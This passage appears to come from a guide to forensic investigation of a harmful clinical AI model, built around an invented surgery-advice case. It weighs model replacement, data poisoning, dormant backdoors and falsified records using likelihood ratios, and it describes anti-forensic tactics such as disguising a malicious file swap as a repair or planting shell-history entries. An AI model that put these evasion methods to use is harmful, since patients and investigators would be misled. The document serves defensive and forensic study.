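A patient's lawyer must also show that the negligent update caused that patient's injury. The new surgery model gives the wrong recommendation for 32 elderly patients, and the old version was also wrong about 10 of them. For those 10, skipping the age-group check probably made no difference to the advice. For the other 22, replaying their cases through the old version can show that it would have given the right recommendation, but the lawyer would still have to show that the surgeon followed the new model's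 advice.

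## Weighing the explanations against each other

At the invented hospital, the replay test pointed clearly to the feature pipeline, but real evidence is often less clear. An investigator may find that the model file doesn't match its approved hash, that a library changed in the same week, and that a new clinic started sending older patients. She then has to assess how well each explanation accounts for each finding, including the explanations she doesn't believe.

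In the table, the "innocent double" is an ordinary event that leaves much the same traces.

| Explanation | Shape of onset | Component that changed | Patients affected | Strongest evidence for | Strongest evidence against | Innocent double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model replacement | Sudden, at a restart | Model file | Usually many kinds | Restoring the old file removes the harm | The file in use is the one that gave good advice | An undocumented repair |
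| Gradual poisoning | A slope, or a small step at each retraining | Training data, then weights | Those near the cut-off, or one group | Correcting the false labels and retraining removes the harm | Nobody retrained the model before the decline | A clerk's coding mistake |
| Dormant backdoor | Begins when the trigger first appears | None | Those whose records contain the trigger | Adding the trigger to ordinary cases changes the advice | The model gives good advice on the harmed patients' exact inputs | A false shortcut learned from honest data |
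| Library update | Sudden, after the update | Library | Those with one unusual value, or near the cut-off | Restoring only the old library removes the harm | Old and new libraries give the same advice | A bug in an official release |
| Feature-pipeline change | Sudden, or on days when data arrives late | Pipeline code or a data feed | Those from one source, or missing one result | The features contradict the raw records | Old and new pipelines produce the same features | A real change of units, badly handled |
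| New input | Sudden, with a new version | Model file and pipeline together | Often one group, while the average improves | Retraining without the input removes the harm | The harm began before the release | A useful test that misleads in older patients |
| Dataset shift | Gradual, or sudden with a new referral contract | None | The new kind of patient | Both versions agree, and the raw records show a new mix | The old version gives the same patients different advice | Already innocent |
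| Falsified inputs | Scattered cases | Patient records | Chosen individuals | The record contradicts the scanner's own copy | Independent copies agree | A typing mistake |

Most of the strongest evidence comes from changing one thing and seeing whether the harm disappears. This kind of experiment can identify the mechanism, but it gives the same result whether the explanation is malicious or innocent.

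### Which tests to run first

The investigator should begin with tests that take minutes and can rule out several explanations at once:

1. Compare the model file, libraries and pipeline code with the versions in use before the decline. If the model file is the same, she can set aside replacement, gradual poisoning and a new input, because all three would have changed it.
2. Compare the dates of deployments and retraining with the window from the cumulative-sum chart. This takes an hour or two and shows which changes to examine first. It rarely clears a change completely, because a fault can lie unnoticed for weeks.
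3. Check the harmed patients' features against the original scans and laboratory reports. For nine patients this takes an afternoon, and it can directly expose a falsified record or a unit error.
4. Run the replay test. Rebuilding the old system may take days, but no other test separates a changed system from changed patients so well.
5. Retrain the model without the suspect records or the new input. This needs the training data, which the vendor may hold, and several repeated runs.
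6. Search for an unknown backdoor, or use an algorithm to trace poisoned records. These searches come last because they can take weeks and a clean result proves little.

The expert panel should start on the first day, alongside everything else. Surgeons may need weeks to review 100 cases, and the other tests can't show whether the advice became worse or only different.

This order makes sense only if the quick tests are reliable. If an intruder had administrator rights on the server, the hashing program there may be compromised too, so the investigator should compute the hashes on another machine.

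### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio (LR) compares how probable a finding is under two explanations:

LR = P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)

E is the finding, H₁ and H₂ are the explanations, and P(E | H₁) is the probability of the finding if H₁ is true. Multiplying the odds of H₁ against H₂ before the finding by this ratio gives the odds after it:

prior odds × LR = posterior odds

If the ratio is 10, the finding multiplies the odds of H₁ against H₂ by 10. If the ratio is 1, the odds stay the same, however alarming the finding looks.

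Gruber (2025) notes that ENFSI, the European network of forensic institutes, advises experts to use likelihood ratios, but that digital forensics has applied them mostly to measurements such as the noise pattern that links a photo to a camera. Schramp and Gruber (2026) examined 13 data-driven attempts to apply likelihood ratios to digital traces. Nobody had tested any of them under real casework conditions, and none covered log data, which is much of the evidence in the surgery case. An investigator who puts numbers on a log entry is therefore relying on judgement. Doing so still helps, because she has to state her assumptions and can see which ones matter.

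### When the hash does not match

In a variant of the example, the hash of the hospital's model file doesn't match the approved one, and a log shows that the server downloaded a file from outside. All the probabilities below are invented.

Before looking at either finding, the investigator assigns a probability of 4% to a malicious replacement, 6% to an innocent undocumented replacement, and 90% to everything else, including library faults, dataset shift and approved updates. She puts the probability of a hash mismatch under either kind of replacement at 95% rather than 100%, because somebody might have put the original file back. Without a replacement, she puts it at 5% rather than zero, because an engineer may have re-saved the approved model or forgotten to record a new hash.

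| | Malicious replacement | Innocent replacement | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Probability of a hash mismatch | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Probability of a logged outside download | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| The three multiplied together | 0.0228 | 0.0342 | 0.00045 |
| Share of the total (0.05745) | about 40% | about 60% | about 1% |

Somebody almost certainly replaced the file. The mismatch is 19 times as likely if the file was replaced as if it wasn't, and the download is 60 times as likely. Together they multiply the odds of a replacement by 1,140, from 9 to 1 against to about 127 to 1 in favour.

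Malice is still less likely than an honest repair. Each finding is as probable under malice as under an honest repair, so the odds between them remain 4 to 6, and more findings of this sort would not change them. If the investigator had begun with 1% for malice and 9% for an honest repair, she would have ended with about 10% and 89%.

Edwards and colleagues suggest storing approved models on a blockchain, a shared ledger whose users can add entries but not alter old ones. Even a harmless re-save produces a mismatch with the stored model, so they go too far when they write that a mismatch means somebody modified the model without the participants' consent. They don't expect widespread use of such ledgers soon, in hospitals or elsewhere.

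To say more about motive, the investigator needs evidence that an attacker is more likely to leave than an honest engineer. Suppose the log entries around the replacement were deleted, and she thinks this would happen in 30% of attacks but only 3% of honest repairs. The ratio is 10, and the probability of malice rises from 40% to 87%. If the hospital's clean-up jobs often delete logs, and the second figure is 15% as a result, the ratio is 2 and the probability rises only to 57%. She should find out how those jobs work before she writes anything about a cover-up.

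*Forensic Science and How Statistics Can Help It* (2023) sorts questions into three levels: the source of the physical evidence, the activity that produced it, and the offence. For the surgery model, these might be whether the file came from the approved release, whether somebody replaced it, and whether somebody sabotaged it. Forensic scientists mainly address source and activity, and the jury usually decides on the offence. The 99% applies to the activity level. It doesn't show that the new file caused the harm, and a replay is still needed to establish that.

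### When the findings are not independent

Multiplying the two ratios assumes that, within each column, a mismatch doesn't change how likely a download is. That is doubtful for the last column, because if an engineer installed an approved update but forgot to record its hash, one event would explain both the download and the mismatch.

In the worst case for the calculation, every download in that column comes with a mismatch, so the probability of seeing both is 0.01, not 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. The probability of a replacement then drops from 99% to 86%, and the probability of malice from 40% to about 35%. The conclusion still holds, but counting more findings from the same event as independent could create a lot of false confidence. For example, a `wget` command, a network record and a new file date may all describe one download, in which case the investigator should count them as one finding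 confirmed by three records.

### Where the prior probabilities could come from

Medical device recalls are one place to look for base rates. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 FDA-cleared AI devices with the agency's recall database. Sixty devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls, and 43.4% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

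The manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors, 44 to a delay or loss of function, 14 to physical hazards, 13 to biochemical hazards and two to changes made after the product reached the market. The last figure may understate how often updates are to blame, because the study left out software updates that nobody labelled as recalls. A vendor who quietly fixed a bad update would not appear in it. The category "diagnostic or measurement error" also describes what went wrong for the patient rather than its cause, so it would cover both a poisoned model and a unit error.

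The 43.4% figure makes early recalls look more dominant than they are, because many of the devices were too new to have had a recall in their fifth year. Recalled devices averaged three recalls each, with wide variation, so a few products may have a large influence on the figure. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counted devices rather than recalls, and found that 43 of 903 had been recalled, after a median of 458 days.

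*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to identifying causes. Of 162 recalls of AI devices, 68 were attributed to software design, and companies were still investigating 37. The five categories for changes to software, processes, labels or suppliers account for only 11. These causes come mainly from the manufacturers' own quality systems. None of the 42 categories used for medical devices in general covers an attack, so a recall of a sabotaged product would have to be recorded under a category such as "other" or "software design".

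*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 113 recalls of 40 devices and attributed 75% to software issues. Examples include scans that went missing or went to several patients. These counts support giving ordinary software faults a high prior. But recalls concern products and seldom cover changes a hospital's engineers made to their own server, so the counts don't justify a figure like 6% for an undocumented replacement.

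Incident databases have the gaps described earlier for MAUDE, the FDA's database of adverse events. Ren and colleagues searched both MAUDE and safety notices from 18 European countries, and found no report in either for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. They may have missed some reports because names didn't match. Even so, a lack of reports is poor evidence that a device is safe.

The hospital's own change records are probably a better source for the prior. Suppose they show 12 undocumented replacements in three years, all of them honest repairs. With so few cases, the true share of malicious replacements could still be as high as 22% (at 95% confidence), and none of the 12 preceded a series of deaths. The investigator can calculate the probability of malice under several priors. If it runs from 10% to 40%, she should report that range, since a single figure would hide how little the evidence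 shows about motive.

### Has anyone attacked a clinical model?

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker changing the advice of a deployed clinical AI model. Abtahi describes the eight healthcare poisoning scenarios as projections, not documented incidents. An intern's sabotage of ByteDance's models shows that insiders do attack AI systems, but it happened at a technology company.

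Attacks may be more common than the few confirmed cases suggest. Suppose attackers had poisoned 20 clinical models, each attack had a 5% chance of detection, and hospitals published half of the attacks they detected. Each attack would then have a 2.5% chance of becoming public, and the chance that none of the 20 became public would be 0.975²⁰, or about 60%.

A low detection rate is plausible because the effects of poisoning can look like bias or dataset shift. Abtahi adds that vendors have legal and reputational reasons to deny or conceal a compromise, and that if many hospitals use the same model, each may see only part of the pattern. But this argument can't establish that attacks are common, because the public record would be just as empty if nobody had attacked any model.

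Tamang reports that in November 2025 a cybersecurity group representing more than 400 healthcare organisations named model poisoning as a threat that needs its own incident response. That is a good reason to prepare for an attack, but it doesn't show how often attacks happen and is not a reason to assume one has occurred. A small prior for an attack, such as 4%, seems defensible when a system fails suddenly with no other sign of an intruder. It should be higher if the hospital has just dismissed an engineer who threatened revenge.

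### When two causes act together

The worked example treats the explanations as exclusive, but a hospital can have several problems at once. An attacker may replace the model file in the week when radiology changes its units. Suppose a replay on 500 cases gives these results:

| | Old pipeline | New pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Old model file | 150 surgery recommendations | 200 |
| New model file | 170 | 240 |

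Together, the two changes add 90 recommendations. The new file adds 20 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, while the pipeline change adds 50 if it comes first and 70 if it comes second. Averaging the two orders gives 30 for the file and 60 for the pipeline, but that split is a convention, so each contribution is better reported as a range.

The question is often easier to answer for an individual patient. The investigator runs that patient's case through all four combinations of file and pipeline. If the new file makes the advice harmful with either pipeline, the file was enough by itself. If the advice is harmful only when both are new, undoing either change would have prevented the harmful advice, and both the attacker and the person who mishandled the units contributed.

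One cause can also lead to another. An honest coding mistake may produce false labels, the model may learn from them at the next retraining, and its bad advice may then create more false labels. A final report that names only one of these causes would miss two other places where the hospital could have stopped the harm. The investigator can add a column to the probability calculation for a combination that seems plausible, but she shouldn't add every possible combination, because she would have to invent most of the numbers.

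### Hidden and planted evidence

People who commit crimes with computers sometimes try to defeat the investigation, a practice called anti-forensics. Baggili and Behzadan list decoys, false evidence and the wiping of traces, and expect criminals to develop versions for AI. Dehghantanha and Homayoun add backdoors that evade inspection, poisoning that resists tracing, and logging set up to suppress useful records. They also warn that the random behaviour of some AI systems gives an attacker an excuse. That excuse should be weak for the surgery model, because a conventional classifier normally gives the same answer to the same input.

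An attacker who understands the table of explanations would make the attack look like an innocent event. To replace the model, they would open a repair ticket, download the file from a server that looks like the vendor's, give it a clear filename and leave the log intact. Each finding would then be about as likely after an attack as after an honest repair.

In the earlier example, an intact log would lower the probability of malice from 40% to about 32%, assuming that 70% of attackers leave the log alone and 97% of honest engineers do. An intact log is therefore only mildly reassuring, and even less so if the likely attacker is skilled.

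False evidence is more dangerous to the innocent. Someone with administrator rights can add a download command to a colleague's shell history in a few seconds. The investigator should give the most weight to records that the suspected person could not reach, such as the network provider's logs, the vendor's download records and the door system's record of who was in the building. Staeves and colleagues point out that third parties often receive data about users' behaviour and may keep it after the original holder deletes it. If the shell history shows a download at 02:10 but the network provider recorded no traffic at that time, somebody may have planted the command.

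A missing trace is evidence against an explanation only if the trace would probably have survived until the investigation. Finding no sign of a download means little if the hospital keeps network logs for seven days and the investigator arrived after six weeks.

### Seeing what one expects to see

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, notice and remember evidence that supports what one already believes. An investigator who suspects sabotage may treat an engineer's midnight login as proof, even though that engineer logs in at midnight every week. One who expects a software fault may stop after finding the changed library and never compare the training data.

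In 2021, Nina Sunde and Itiel Dror gave 53 digital forensic examiners the same evidence file with different background information about the case. The background affected how many traces the examiners found, and examiners given the same background also disagreed with each other. A second examiner's agreement is therefore worth more if that examiner worked independently and didn't know the first one's theory.

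Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend keeping a "null hypothesis" on the list, that the model worked as built and gave harmful advice without any attack. Casey (2025), in *Handling Error and Uncertainty in Forensic Computing*, stresses that an examiner observes only the results of an event, and recommends evaluating the evidence under competing explanations. For the surgery model, the investigator could write down what each explanation predicts before running the replay. She could also label the model files A and B and ask a colleague who doesn't know which is suspect to compare them.

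An expert's choice of what to present can also introduce bias. *Digital evidence, ‘absence’ of data and ambiguous patterns of reasoning* (Biedermann and Vuille, 2016) uses a Swiss attempted-homicide case to show how a partial presentation of scientific evidence disadvantages the defence. In the hospital case, it would be true but misleading for an expert to tell the court only that the hash mismatch is 19 times as probable after a malicious replacement, because it is also 19 times as probable after an honest repair.

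### What a court asks of the method

American federal judges decide whether a jury may hear an expert's opinion. Until the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision in 1993, the main test was general acceptance by the relevant scientists. Since then, judges have weighed the four factors that Baggili and Behzadan took as their standard: testing, error rate, peer review and general acceptance. Judges use these factors flexibly and also consider whether the expert applied the method properly to the case.

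Hash comparison should pass easily, because the chance that two different files share a hash by accident is essentially zero, according to SWGDE's *Establishing Confidence in DME* (2018), guidance from an American working group on digital evidence. But the guidance also warns that a badly written program could produce the same hash every time. That would be a systematic error, which appears whenever certain conditions are present, so a statistical error rate, which suits random errors, could be misleading here.

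The investigator can check the hashing program by running it on a file with a known hash, then changing one byte and running it again. NIST (2022) reported in a draft review that tests of more than 250 widely used forensic tools found mostly minor anomalies. It also noted that nobody can test every tool with every source of evidence. Few of those tools were built to examine AI models, so the finding is little evidence that a backdoor scanner is reliable.

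The AI-specific tests are harder to defend in court. Some have published error rates, but those rates are for photographs or language models and vary greatly with the type of attack. UTrace, the poison-tracing method, caught 99.8% of attackers in one test and none in another. An expert who quoted only the first figure in a case about surgical records could fairly be challenged on cross-examination. The replay test is easier to defend because the other side's expert can repeat it with the same files and cases.

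Courts may also be wary of an expert's likelihood ratio. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017) argues that such a ratio is personal, and that probability theory doesn't justify an expert giving it to a juror to use as the juror's own. This seems right for the hospital example, where the figures are invented. Another investigator could reasonably assume that 15% of honest engineers delete logs instead of 3%, which would change the answer from 87% to 57%.

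*The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific* (2024) suggests how jurors could judge the expert's opinion for themselves from records of how the method performed in cases where the truth was known. Suppose a laboratory detected sabotage in 80% of the test systems that colleagues had sabotaged, and made no false accusations in 30 clean ones. With so few clean systems, the true rate of false accusations could be as high as about 9.5%. A cautious juror could then justify a likelihood ratio of only about 8 (0.80 / 0.095), even if the expert claimed 1,000. No laboratory is known to have run such a trial on clinical AI, though it would be fairly cheap.

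The required standard of proof also matters. Civil cases usually require a claim to be more likely than not, while criminal convictions require proof beyond reasonable doubt. In the worked example, the 99% probability of a replacement would meet the civil standard, but the 40% probability of malice would meet neither. Even a probability of 87% would leave about one chance in eight that the accused was only repairing the system.

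### Grading each claim

Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend grading each claim in the report by how much access to the model the investigator had when gathering the evidence, with the highest confidence for white-box evidence and the lowest for outputs alone. They also advise investigators with only partial access to state which parts of the model they could not examine.

Access is a reasonable starting point but a crude measure. A hospital with only the file and its logs can be nearly certain that the file changed. A vendor with every weight may still be unsure which records caused the harm, because the tracing methods are approximate. It seems better to grade each claim by the evidence for it, and to use access to explain what is missing. The hospital's report might read:

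| Claim | Access needed | Confidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surgery rate rose after week 5 | Outputs only | High | The log covers every case |
| The advice became worse | Outputs and medical records | Medium | The expert panel reviewed only 100 cases |
| Somebody replaced the model file | File, approved hash and logs | High | Two findings agree, and no approved update fits |
| The new file caused most of the change | Both files and a working replay | High | Restoring the old file removed it |
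| The replacement was malicious | Records of people as well as the model | Low | The traces also fit an honest repair |

AlBusaidi, Mat Kiah and Abdul Waha, in *Toward a unified methodology for preliminary digital evidence assessment*, combine a graded "Certainty Scale" with Bayesian reasoning to make such opinions more consistent. A shared scale helps readers compare reports, but two experts can still choose different grades for the same log. Casey, in *‘On Expert Testimony’*, warns that courts increasingly hear from experts who present their opinions on digital evidence as fact and don't explain how they reached them. The last column of the table is therefore more important than the grade.

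### Reports to regulators

Regulators expect a report of a death long before this analysis is finished. In the United States, the hospital has ten working days to report a death, while the manufacturer has its own deadline, generally 30 calendar days after it learns of a reportable event. That shortens to five working days if the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Under FDA rules, submitting a report is not an admission that the device caused the death.

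European device law gives the manufacturer at most 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if a patient has died or unexpectedly suffered serious harm, and 2 if there is a serious threat to public health. The manufacturer may send an incomplete first report and add to it later. Hospitals' reporting duties vary by country. If an attacker altered patients' records, that is also a personal data breach, and the hospital normally has 72 hours to tell the data protection authority.

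According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, Article 73 of the EU AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, and Article 26 requires deployers to inform the provider and the authorities. If the hospital can't reach the vendor, the vendor's reporting duty passes to the hospital. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental-rights law, because device law already covers deaths and injuries. These duties should matter for most surgery models only from August 2028, when the postponed high-risk rules start applying to medical devices.

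The first report should describe what the hospital knows: the surgery rate rose from 30% to 48%, several patients died, staff have disconnected the model, and the cause is unknown. Calling the incident a cyberattack at this stage could harm an innocent engineer and bias everyone who later examines the evidence. Calling it a software fault could delay a warning to other hospitals that use the same model. If the investigator later finds the mismatched hash, the hospital can within hours send the regulator the hash, the approved version and the date of the change. Other hospitals can then check their own files while she is still working out who replaced the file at this one.
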